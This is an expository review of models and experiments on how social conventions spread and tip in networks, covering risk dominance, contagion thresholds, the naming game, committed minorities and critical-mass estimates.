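A convention with q below one half is risk-dominant, which means it is the better choice for someone who thinks each neighbour is equally likely to use either convention. It need not be the one with the highest payoff. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives an example in which two users of A earn 3 each, two users of B earn 4 each, and in a mixed pair the A user earns 2 and the B user earns nothing. The threshold for adopting A is 2/5, so A is risk-dominant even though everyone would be better off if they all used B.

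### When a small group can convert everyone

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asked when a new convention can spread from a finite group to an infinite population through best replies alone. Adopting the convention is a best reply when at least a fraction q of a person's neighbours have adopted it. The contagion threshold of a network is the largest q at which the convention can spread this way. On a line where everyone has one neighbour on each side, one adopting neighbour is half of a person's contacts, so two adjacent adopters can convert everyone if q is at most one half.

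If everyone has four neighbours and q is 40%, a person needs two adopting neighbours to adopt the convention. On a ring where people are linked to the nearest two on each side, three adjacent adopters are enough for it to spread. Each of them has two adopting neighbours and keeps the convention. The people just outside the group also have two, so they switch, and the group grows by one person at each end.

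On a large random network, a convention does not spread from three linked adopters. Such a network has few short loops, so someone just outside the group usually has only one neighbour in it. One adopter among four neighbours is below the threshold for adopting the convention. The table gives Morris's thresholds for several networks.

| Network | Neighbours per person | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|---|
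| Line, nearest person on each side | 2 | 1/2 |
| Line, nearest two on each side | 4 | 1/2 |
| Square lattice | 4 | 1/4 |
| Square lattice with diagonal links | 8 | 3/8 |
| Tree (similar to a large random network) | 4 | 1/4 |
| Line of villages, ten people in each | 11 | 1/11 |

In the last network, the ten people in each village all know each other, and each also knows one person in each of the two neighbouring villages. Most of a person's friends are friends with one another, but new conventions hardly spread. Clustering helps them spread only if the clusters overlap enough that people at the edge of one have several contacts in the next.

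Morris explains the barrier in terms of cohesive groups. Members of a group using the old convention never switch if more than 1 − q of each member's neighbours are also in the group. When q is 40%, that share is 60%. Nine of a villager's eleven neighbours, or 82%, are in the same village, so any village can keep the old convention even if all the others switch. Two conventions can also coexist indefinitely on the four-neighbour lattice for any q from 1/4 to 3/4.

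No network has a contagion threshold above one half, so only a risk-dominant convention can spread this way. Morris shows that the threshold is close to one half if the number of people within n steps of someone grows slowly with n and links are fairly uniform. A few long links do not necessarily prevent contagion. For example, if each person on a line has 20 contacts on each side, plus at most three links in a tree that connects distant places, the threshold is still at least 20/43, or about 47%.

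A new convention also spreads more easily if its first users are scattered at random through a very large population. Morris cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi which suggests that the threshold on the four-neighbour lattice then rises from 1/4 to 1/2. This is probably because other adopters at a cluster's edges let it keep growing when it could not do so by itself.

### Which convention wins in the long run

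If people always choose a best reply, the outcome depends on where the population starts. If they occasionally make mistakes or experiment, the population can eventually leave any convention, but some are far easier to leave than others. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) uses this difference to predict which convention prevails. In Young's model, people know only part of what others did in the past, choose a best reply to it, and sometimes err. As errors become very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at one convention, which Young calls stochastically stable.

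Weidenholzer illustrates the calculation with a well-mixed population of 101 people and q = 40%. For the population to leave the old convention, 40 people have to adopt the new one by mistake, and for it to go back, 60 have to make the opposite mistake. If each mistake has a small probability ε, the probabilities of these two changes are of the order of ε⁴⁰ and ε⁶⁰. The second is smaller by a factor of ε²⁰, so in the long run the population almost always uses the new, risk-dominant convention.

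But the population may never reach the long-run outcome. If each person errs independently 5% of the time, 40 of the 101 people will err in the same round about once in 10²⁵ rounds. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines what happens in large well-mixed populations.

The change to the new convention is much faster on a ring where everyone has two neighbours on each side. Three adjacent mistakes are enough to start it, and with 101 places where they could occur, they happen about once every 80 rounds. The new convention then gains about two people per round, if no further mistakes interfere. Adding more people does not make the first cluster harder to form. Returning to the old convention is difficult because it takes at least 33 mistakes to break up every group of three adjacent adopters.

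This asymmetry also makes the prediction less sensitive to how people err. Weidenholzer describes Bergin and Lipman's objection that people may experiment more when they are dissatisfied. Suppose that users of the old, higher-payoff convention err with probability ε² and users of the new one with probability ε. In the well-mixed population, the probability of leaving the old convention is then about ε⁸⁰, and the probability of going back is about ε⁶⁰, so the old convention now wins. On the ring, the new convention still wins, because leaving the old one takes three mistakes, with a probability of about ε⁶, while going back takes at least 33, with a probability of at most about ε³³.

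Local interaction therefore speeds up the move to a risk-dominant convention, even when that convention has a lower payoff than the old one. This result depends on people choosing best replies. In other models Weidenholzer reviews, people imitate those with the highest payoffs, and the convention with the higher payoff can win, both in well-mixed populations and on some networks.

### Why highly connected networks change slowly

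The ring and the well-mixed population differ both in how many neighbours people have and in how those neighbours are arranged. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, showed that the arrangement is what matters. They assumed that people are less likely to make a mistake when it would reduce their payoff more, and calculated how long a risk-dominant convention takes to replace another.

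The calculation is like finding the lowest pass over a mountain range. Take any order in which people could switch to the new convention. After each switch, calculate

(links between adopters and others) − (1 − 2q) × (sum of the adopters' degrees).

The links in the first term hold adopters back, and the second term measures how much the payoffs favour the new convention. The highest value reached is the barrier for that order. Let Γ be the barrier for the order with the lowest one. When mistakes are rare, the waiting time is roughly e^(2βΓ), where β measures how closely people stick to best replies. (In some networks, a small, tightly knit part is slower than the whole, and its barrier then determines the waiting time.)

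Suppose again that everyone has four neighbours and q is 40%, so 1 − 2q is 0.2. On the ring, the value is 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.2 after one person switches and 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 4.4 after two neighbours have. A third adjacent adopter lowers it to 3.6, and it keeps falling as more people next to them switch. The barrier is therefore 4.4 for a ring of a hundred people or a million.

On a random network, a new adopter at the edge of the group has one link to the group and three to people outside it, so each switch raises the number of links between adopters and others by two. The payoff term rises by only 0.8, so each switch adds 1.2 to the value until the group covers enough of the network for loops to matter. The barrier grows in proportion to the population, and the waiting time grows exponentially.

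For random networks where everyone has k neighbours, Montanari and Saberi's condition for this slow change is equivalent to q > 1/k. Morris's contagion on a tree also fails above this threshold. When q is below 1/k, one adopting neighbour is enough to make a person switch.

The square lattice has the same contagion threshold as the random network, but mistakes affect it differently. With q at 40%, a rectangular block of adopters cannot grow by best replies, because everyone outside has at most one neighbour in it. If one person beside the block switches by mistake, the next person along that side has two adopting neighbours and switches too, and so on until the whole row has switched. Mistakes can also erode the block, but it tends to grow once it reaches a certain size, which does not depend on the size of the population. Montanari and Saberi prove that change is fast on all networks where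 people are linked only to others nearby in a space with few dimensions, such as a city map.

Diseases show the opposite pattern, because a single infected contact can pass them on. Long links bring a disease to new places, but they leave the first users of a new convention surrounded by people who use the old one.

The network matters less if the new convention is much better or people often depart from best replies. *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2012) studies conventions in which mismatches have a payoff of zero. Suppose 5% of people adopt the new convention even when none of their neighbours has. If its payoff is at least 150% higher than the old one's, it reaches half the population in fewer than 80 rounds on average, on any network without isolated people. Each person gets an average of one chance per round to reconsider.

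With a gain of 150%, q is about 29%, so adopting is not quite a best reply for someone with one adopting neighbour in four. But in Kreindler and Young's model, that person still adopts 41% of the time. They found that, at the same error rate, a gain of 83% guarantees fast spread in networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* extends this kind of bound to several competing innovations. Network structure therefore matters most when the improvement is modest and people seldom experiment.

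### Simple and complex contagion

The sociologists Centola and Macy drew a similar distinction in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) between simple contagions, which can spread through a single contact, and complex contagions, which require confirmation from several people. Diseases and news about jobs are usually simple contagions. The paper's examples of complex contagions include risky social movements and unproven technologies. People may hesitate to join or adopt these because they doubt their value or don't want to differ from their friends.

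*Understanding Diffusion* gives an example of a simple contagion in which news of a job spreads through a network where everyone has four neighbours. Replacing a few local links with long ones lets the news reach everyone in five days instead of fourteen.

The same change can stop a complex contagion. An example is the ring with two neighbours on each side, when people adopt only after two of their neighbours have. If persons 1 and 2 have adopted, three links connect them to persons 3 and 4: 1–3, 2–3 and 2–4. Person 3 adopts because of 1 and 2, and person 4 then adopts because of 2 and 3. Replacing any one of these links with a long link stops the spread there. For example, without 1–3, persons 3 and 4 each have only one adopting neighbour. The long link gives a distant person one adopting neighbour, which is not enough either.

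Centola and Macy call a set of links between two parts of a network a bridge, whose width depends on how many links it contains. Simple contagions benefit from long bridges, even those only one link wide, while complex contagions need wide bridges. In Morris's example, the bridges between villages are narrow relative to the number of contacts people have, so conventions hardly spread from one village to another.

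*Complex contagions* (2022) argues that strong ties tend to form wide bridges because close friends often share friends. This would explain why innovations from farm equipment to Twitter spread geographically. Wide bridges can also cover long distances, as when many members of two distant groups are in contact online.

However, *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) challenges the conclusion that long links slow complex contagions. In its models, people sometimes adopt even when fewer of their neighbours have adopted than the threshold requires. Under this assumption, randomly rewiring links or adding random ones sped up the spread in hundreds of real social networks. Adding links between people who already had a friend in common sped it up less.

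A long link can help in this case because someone far away occasionally adopts after seeing a single adopter. If one of that person's neighbours does the same, the two can start a new cluster, which then grows through local links. This does not contradict Montanari and Saberi's result, which applies when mistakes are very rare and long links are common enough to prevent local clusters from growing. Whether to create long or local links therefore depends on how often people adopt something after seeing only one other person use it, which we cannot infer from the network's shape alone.

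In threshold models, a person adopts a convention once enough of their individual contacts have adopted it. *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (Ferraz de Arruda, Aleta and Moreno, 2024) reviews models in which groups influence a person as a whole, but notes that few experiments have tested them.

### Agreeing on a name

The naming game models how a population with no existing convention settles on one of many equally good names for something. At each step, a speaker picks a name at random from those they know, or invents one if they know none, and says it to a neighbour. If the neighbour already knows the name, both forget all their other names. If not, the neighbour adds it to their list.

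Suppose someone who knows only name A meets someone who knows both A and B. If the first person speaks, both end up with only A. If the second person speaks, they say A half the time, and both again end up with only A. The other half of the time they say B, and both then know both names. If each person is equally likely to speak, the pair settles on A with probability 3/4. The more common name gains from such meetings, so in a large well-mixed population with two names, the majority name wins. *The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) contrasts this with random copying, or neutral drift, in which neither name gains on average.

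On a square lattice, neighbours quickly agree on a name, but different regions settle on different ones. Names then displace each other slowly at the borders between regions, and the time to reach consensus grows in proportion to the population. In a well-mixed population with two names, it grows only with the logarithm of the population. Random and scale-free networks are closer to the well-mixed case, because links between distant places keep regions from forming.

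Long links help people agree on a first convention but can make it harder to replace. They expose everyone to the same names early on, so one name soon becomes common everywhere. Later, the same links connect a small group of people who try something new mostly to users of the old convention. On a lattice, agreement takes longer, but a better convention can start in one neighbourhood and spread.

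### Hubs and rival conventions

Whether hubs speed up consensus depends on who copies whom. Baronchelli compares two versions of random copying on scale-free networks. If a randomly chosen person copies a neighbour, as in death-birth updating, hubs speed up consensus. If that person instead passes their choice to a neighbour, as in birth-death updating, hubs slow consensus because they keep receiving other people's choices and changing their own.

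When people choose best replies, a hub can create local agreement and preserve it even when the rest of the population follows a different convention. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, 15 of whom have no other contacts. The best reply for these 15 is always to match the hub, so they quickly do. With q at 40%, the hub will switch only if at least eight neighbours have switched, but at most five can switch before it does. The hub and these 15 neighbours therefore keep their old convention even if everyone else adopts the new one.

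Mistakes can move such a group off its convention, depending on how often hubs make them. If hubs err as often as anyone else, one mistake by the hub may be enough, because its followers may switch before it changes back. In Montanari and Saberi's model, people are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff, and a hub has more to lose because it deals with more people. For a star with q = 40%, their formula gives a barrier of 6.4 with 20 leaves and 32 with 100 leaves, so the larger hub takes far longer to switch.

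In *Topological Traps Control Flow on Real Networks*, Roca, Lozano and colleagues (2010) found that simulated populations on real social networks often failed to settle on one convention, while those on artificial networks rarely failed. They traced the failures to links between people with different numbers of contacts in parts of the network with few alternative paths. Baronchelli reports that strongly separated communities can also delay or prevent agreement in the naming game.

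The number of links also affects coordination. Raducha and San Miguel (2022), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, studied two equally good conventions and found that populations coordinated only if people had enough neighbours. The number required depended on the size of the population when people imitated their most successful neighbour, but not when they chose the best reply to what their neighbours were doing.

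Data from Twitter suggest that well-connected people can help a convention succeed. Baronchelli reports that users proposed many ways to mark a repeated message before "RT" and "via" became dominant. Active, well-connected users had proposed and adopted these two early. But these users may also have been better at choosing a practical format, so the data do not isolate the effect of their position in the network.

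### Experiments on conventions

In 2015, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of up to 96 people play a version of the naming game. In each round, two network neighbours saw the same picture of a face and each proposed a name for it without seeing the other's choice. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. After each round, players saw only their own and their partner's choices, and they were not rewarded for agreement across the whole group. A single name still took over when anyone could meet anyone. In spatial networks, where people met only those nearby, several names survived in separate clusters, as the model predicts.

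Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that groups of AI language models also develop shared names when they play this kind of game in random pairs. A group could favour a particular name even when its members showed no preference individually. Because the pairs were random, the result applies to well-mixed populations, and the study did not test the effect of network structure.

Other experiments reward agreement across the whole group. Baronchelli describes one by Kearns and colleagues in which 36 people chose between red and blue and earned money only if everyone agreed. They succeeded in 57% of trials when colour preferences were split evenly and assigned at random, and in 89% when a well-connected minority had its own preferred colour. In a similar experiment by Judd and colleagues, which began with six separate communities, long links made agreement easier. Both results fit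 the idea that hubs and long links help a population reach a first agreement, though people may also give way more readily when they know that everyone must agree.

There is less evidence on which convention people choose when one is safer (risk-dominant) and another pays more. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), people in fixed groups of three quickly settled on the better-paying convention. Those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the safer one, as Ellison's model predicts.

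In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) had people play the stag hunt on a highly clustered network and on a random one. In simulations, clustering had helped populations reach the better-paying outcome, but people did not reach it more often on the clustered network. They did not simply choose the best reply to what their neighbours had just done. New simulations using the rule that people had actually followed matched the experiment.

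## How a minority overturns an established norm

The new conventions in the previous section spread mostly because people gained by adopting them once enough neighbours had. When two conventions are equally good, nobody gains by being the first to leave the established one. One explanation of how such norms change is that a committed minority keeps to a new convention whatever others do. Theories of critical mass predict that the old convention survives while this minority is below a certain share of the population and collapses once the minority exceeds that share.

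### Where the figure of 10% comes from

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, added committed people, who always use the new name A, to the naming game. They make up a share p of a large well-mixed population, and everyone else starts with the old name B. As before, a listener who doesn't know the name the speaker uses learns it, and if the listener already knows it, both people keep only that name. Committed people also speak and listen, but they never learn B.

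Let n_A and n_B be the shares of uncommitted people who know only A or only B, and n_AB the share who know both. If everyone speaks once per unit of time on average,

dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_A + (3/2)p n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_B − p n_B.

The last term in each equation is the effect of the committed people. They teach A to people who know only B, at rate p n_B. They also make people who know both names drop B. This happens whenever the committed person speaks, and half the time when the other person speaks, which gives the factor of 3/2.

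Now let z be the share of the population that still knows the old name, so z = n_B + n_AB. When the shares stop changing, the second equation gives n_B = z². Putting this into the first leaves two possibilities. Either z = 0 and the old name has gone, or

z³ − (2 − p/2)z + 1 + p/2 = 0.

For small p, this equation has two solutions between 0 and 1. The higher one is a stable state in which most people use the old name, and the lower one is a tipping point. As p rises, the two solutions approach each other.

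| Committed share (p) | Share who know the old name, stable state | Share who know the old name, tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 62% |
| 5% | 94% | 67% |
| 9.79% | 81% | 81% |
| Above 9.79% | 0% | None |

The two solutions meet at p = 9.79%. Above this value neither exists, so the old name disappears. Just below it, the old convention still looks secure, because 65% of the population knows only the old name and the committed people have fully converted only about another 10%.

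In a finite population, the people committed to the new name always win eventually, because nobody is equally committed to the old one. The time this takes grows exponentially with population size if their share of the population is below the threshold, but only logarithmically if it is above. Baronchelli reports thresholds from 10% to 40% in versions of the model where people differ in how committed they are.

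### An experiment with planted minorities

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Participants played the face-naming game from Centola and Baronchelli's 2015 experiment in random pairs, gaining $0.10 for each match and losing $0.10 for each mismatch. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began using the same alternative name every time. The other players could not tell who the confederates were.

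The researchers ran five trials, each with one group that was less than 25% confederates and one that was at least 25%.

| Confederates | Outcome among the other players |
|---|---|
| Below 25% (five groups; the largest minority was 21%) | The old name survived; on average 6% used the new name at the end |
| 25–27% | 72–100% used the new name |
| 31% | Everyone used the new name |

All five larger minorities won over a majority, and all five smaller ones failed, though ten groups is a small sample. In one trial, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

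The 25% threshold is lower than it would be if players had known what everyone was doing. The two names were equally good, so fully informed players choosing the best reply would have switched only once half the population used the new name. The actual players knew only the names they had recently heard. Centola and colleagues modelled them as using whichever name they had heard most often in their last M encounters. With M = 12, this rule correctly predicted about 80% of choices and gave a threshold of 24.2% for large populations.

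Short memories help the minority because a small sample can be misleading. Suppose 25% of the population uses the new name. If someone remembers four encounters, there is a 5% chance that more than half of them involved the new name. With twelve encounters the chance is 1.4%, and with a hundred it is below one in ten million. When a few people switch by chance, others hear the new name more often. In the model, a minority of little more than 10% can be enough when people remember four encounters, but 40% is needed when they remember a hundred. A similar effect probably explains the low threshold in the naming game of Xie and colleagues, where one successful conversation is enough to make a person forget the old name.

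Population size has little effect on the threshold, which stays at 24.2% from 1,000 to 100,000 people. In small groups, chance makes the outcome less predictable, and each person is a larger share of the group. In a group of 20, going from four committed members to five raises the minority from 20% to 25%. Payoffs matter more than population size. If the new name has twice the payoff of the old one, the model's threshold falls below 10%.

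### When leaving a norm is costly

People often punish those who break a norm, which can keep a harmful norm in place even when most would prefer another. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied this with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, randomly paired players chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue, and it became the norm in every group. Then players' preferences switched to green one by one, at random times, until everyone would have earned more from green.

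Two players who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group chose the other colour. The first people to leave blue therefore paid the most. Let b be the extra reward for choosing the colour one prefers and s the maximum penalty. If a share f of the others choose green, a player who prefers green gains from switching once b is at least s(1 − 2f). The tipping threshold is therefore

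f = 0.5 − 0.5b/s.

There were no confederates, so somebody had to switch first, at a loss. In the model, people do this if they expect their own switch to bring the change forward by at least s/b − 1 rounds. That is 1.5 rounds with a threshold of 30% and about six with a threshold of 43%. Few people are likely to think their own switch could bring the change forward by six rounds.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
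|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for those who led the way | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

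When players could set the penalty, they raised it over time, which kept them in the worse norm. Andreoni and colleagues think the players wanted to avoid the losses of a transition. Players who had just paid a large penalty were especially likely to vote for higher ones.

The poll worked without changing any payoffs. Players already knew how quickly preferences would shift, but the poll gave them a shared signal that it was time to switch. Faster feedback made people less willing to try, because those who switched early soon saw that few others had followed. Rewards for leaders produced more early switchers in every group, but did not encourage the slightly more cautious people who had to switch next. With six groups per condition, small differences between the interventions could be due to chance, but the contrast between the baseline and the conditions with lower thresholds is much clearer.

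Those who switched early tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. A simulation study, *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences*, suggests that anticonformists, people who always oppose the majority, can help overturn a norm. A population needed only about half as many anticonformists to change its norm as it did people who ignore social pressure and follow their own preferences. Anticonformists start to leave a norm before it has become harmful, and they can also lead the return to it if circumstances change again.

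### Hubs, clusters and random placement

Both experiments paired people at random, so neither tested the effect of a network. Suppose people choose best replies and switch once 40% of their neighbours use the new convention. In a well-mixed population, 40% of people would have to be committed to it. If everyone has four neighbours, two committed neighbours are enough to make a person switch, and the share of committed people required in the whole population depends on where they are in the network.

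On a large random network, let x be the chance that a neighbour of someone who has not switched has not switched either. That neighbour must be uncommitted and have at most one adopter among its three other neighbours. If a share p of people, chosen at random, are committed, this gives

x = (1 − p)(3x² − 2x³).

When the committed share p is above 1/9, the only solution is x = 0, so a random committed minority of just over 11% converts practically everyone. Just below that threshold, about 34% of the population, including the committed people, ends up using the new convention.

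On a ring where each person is linked to the two nearest people on each side, two committed people convert everyone if they are at most four places apart.

| Population | Position of committed people | Committed share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Any | 40% | Everyone switches |
| Large random network, four neighbours each | Random | Just over 11% | Practically everyone switches |
| Ring of 1,000, four neighbours each | Two side by side | 0.2% | Everyone switches |
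| The same ring | 20 at random | 2% | Everyone switches in about 80% of cases |
| The same ring | Every fifth person | 20% | Nobody else switches |

Spreading activists evenly through a network can be the worst strategy when people need confirmation from two neighbours before they adopt a new norm, because everyone else then has exactly one activist as a neighbour. Random placement does better because some activists end up close together by chance.

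Hubs are effective at spreading a convention to people who have few other contacts. In the earlier example of a hub with 20 neighbours, 15 of whom know nobody else, all 15 adopt the hub's convention if the hub is committed to it. But a hub is only one of four influences on someone with four contacts, so the convention may not spread beyond the hub's immediate followers.

*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025), a research review, recommends building support in clusters instead of relying on highly connected people. It cites work by Guilbeault and Centola in which the usual measures of centrality predicted how far simple contagions would spread but not complex ones, for which being near a wide bridge mattered more. It also cites a field study in rural India in which local elders had only a marginal effect on the adoption of malaria prevention.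 Targeting people with moderate views may also help, since the most enthusiastic are likely to switch anyway.

These large differences come from a strict best-reply rule. Structure has less effect when people respond to remembered encounters. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, the threshold was only slightly lower on random networks where everyone has ten neighbours than in a well-mixed population. It was still above 20%. Xie and colleagues also found a slightly lower threshold on sparse random networks.

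### Committed people who move around

Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated a committed minority whose members sometimes swapped places with a neighbour, which changed their contacts. Ordinary people did not move on their own, and they followed the majority of what they had seen around them in the current step and the last few. When committed people never moved, they had to make up about 25% of the population to overturn the norm. Even a little movement reduced this share to about a tenth of that.

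On a lattice with four neighbours per person, an ordinary person without memory switches when at least three neighbours use the new convention and keeps their current choice in a tie. Moving activists occasionally surround someone by chance. Once they have converted four people who form a square, each of the four has two converted neighbours, which is a tie, so they can keep the new convention after the activists leave. Longer memories make such squares harder to create, because people still remember what their neighbours used to do.

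The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of movement, because Shymanski and colleagues started with committed people evenly spread over the network, which makes it hard for them to support one another if they cannot move. The threshold also depends on the length of the run, and was lower after 5,000 steps than after 200. In most settings with movement, the minority eventually won. According to their fitted formula, doubling the committed share cuts the time to full adoption to about a third.

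The timing of ordinary people's contacts matters too. Everall and colleagues cite simulations by Karimi and Holme in which bursts of contact allowed a behaviour to spread on networks that were otherwise hard to tip. Counting contacts over a longer period had opposite effects depending on whether people responded to the number of adopters they had met or to the fraction of their contacts who had adopted. Over a longer period, someone is likely to meet more adopters, but also more people who have not adopted.

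### Persuasion in groups

People often discuss norms in groups, with one person speaking to several others at once. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) extends the naming game to such groups by using hypergraphs. A speaker says a name to the whole group. If all the listeners know it, the group agrees on it with probability β, and its members forget any other name. Otherwise, the listeners who did not know the name learn it. A low β represents imperfect communication, in which people understand a new name but are slow to give up the old one.

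In simulations based on face-to-face contacts among 327 French high-school students, a single committed person converted everyone in 95% of runs when β was 0.336, but had almost no effect when β was 1.

It seems odd that a minority should do better when people are harder to persuade, but a calculation for pairs explains it. Take a person who knows both names in a large well-mixed population where everyone else knows only the old one. Per unit of time, this person speaks once and listens once on average. Half the time they say the new name, so they teach it to 0.5 people. They forget it with probability β when they listen, and with probability β/2 when they speak, because half the time they say the old name. The new name therefore spreads if

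0.5 > 1.5β, or β < 1/3.

The same calculation for groups of three gives β < 2/5, because each speaker teaches two people at once. When β is near these values, the new name can survive long enough for a very small committed group to decide the outcome. If β is much higher, people who have just learned the new name soon forget it.

If β is too low, however, the old name also survives. With 3% of people committed to the new name, Iacopini and colleagues found that both names persisted at β = 0.28, while the new name took over at β = 0.41. They found this in six datasets, including workplace contacts, emails and bill sponsorship in the US Congress. At high β, the old name survived.

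The range of β in which the minority won narrowed as group size rose from two to five, then widened again in larger groups of up to 40. In a larger group, it is less likely that all the listeners know the new name, but each agreement converts more people. This result depends partly on the requirement that every listener know the name. When only one listener had to know it, larger groups made it easier for the minority to win at high β.

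Groups can also create a tipping point without any committed people. In 2019, Iacopini, Petri, Alain Barrat and Vito Latora studied a behaviour that spreads on a simplicial complex, a hypergraph in which every group also contains all its smaller subgroups. People can adopt the behaviour from one contact, or from two adopters in the same group of three, and they sometimes give it up. If ρ is the share of adopters and people give up the behaviour at rate 1, then in a well-mixed approximation

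dρ/dt = −ρ + λρ(1 − ρ) + λ_Δρ²(1 − ρ),

where λ is the strength of influence from single contacts and λ_Δ the strength of influence from groups. Without groups, the behaviour dies out whenever λ is below 1. If λ = 0.8 and λ_Δ = 2.5, there are two stable states, one with no adopters and one with 53%. A population that starts below 15% adopters ends in the first and one that starts above 15% ends in the second. As in the group games with abrupt transitions, the tipping point exists because the influence of two people together is more than the sum of their separate influences.

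### Thresholds outside the laboratory

Iacopini and colleagues list estimates from real societies of how large a minority must be to overturn a norm, and these differ more than a hundredfold. Qualitative studies of women in corporate leadership proposed a critical mass of 30%, and related work suggested almost 40%. An analysis of changes in English and Spanish usage concluded that a committed 0.3% of the population could impose a new norm. The first two figures are hypotheses based on observation, and no one varied the size of the minority to test them. The minority in the language study may have had help from institutions, since Everall and colleagues list institutional intervention among the main mechanisms in that study.

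In the models and empirical studies reviewed by Everall and colleagues, tipping points ranged from 10% to 43%, with averages of 24% for models and 27% for empirical results. These averages seem to support a general figure of about 25%, but they are a poor guide to how many committed people it takes to begin. The review defined the tipping point as the share of adopters when adoption was accelerating fastest, which includes everyone already converted. In most of the models, the initial adopters were a single person or less than 5% of the population.

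| Evidence | What the percentage counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Naming game in pairs | People who never switch | 9.8% |
| Experiment on naming faces | People who never switch | Between 21% and 25% |
| Experiment with blue and green | People who must have switched before others gain by following | 23–43%, set by the payoffs |
| Contagion in groups | Adopters at the start, who may later give up | 15% in the example above |
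| Review of models and empirical studies | All adopters when adoption accelerates fastest | 10–43% |

The share of committed people needed to overturn a norm depends on the setting. In *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026), it ranges from a small minority to almost 50% as the model's parameters change. Centola and colleagues do not expect their 25% figure to be universal. They point out that their players had no emotional attachment to the old name, whereas people are often attached to established norms.

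Some populations have no tipping point. In some cases in Everall and colleagues' data, a behaviour spread little further after a quarter of the population had adopted it. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) models one reason for this. The same campaign can tip a norm, do very little or provoke a backlash, depending on how burdensome adoption is and how much people care about fairness. Tipping is more likely when many people are uncomfortable doing less than others, and less likely when many are self-interested or resent doing more than others.
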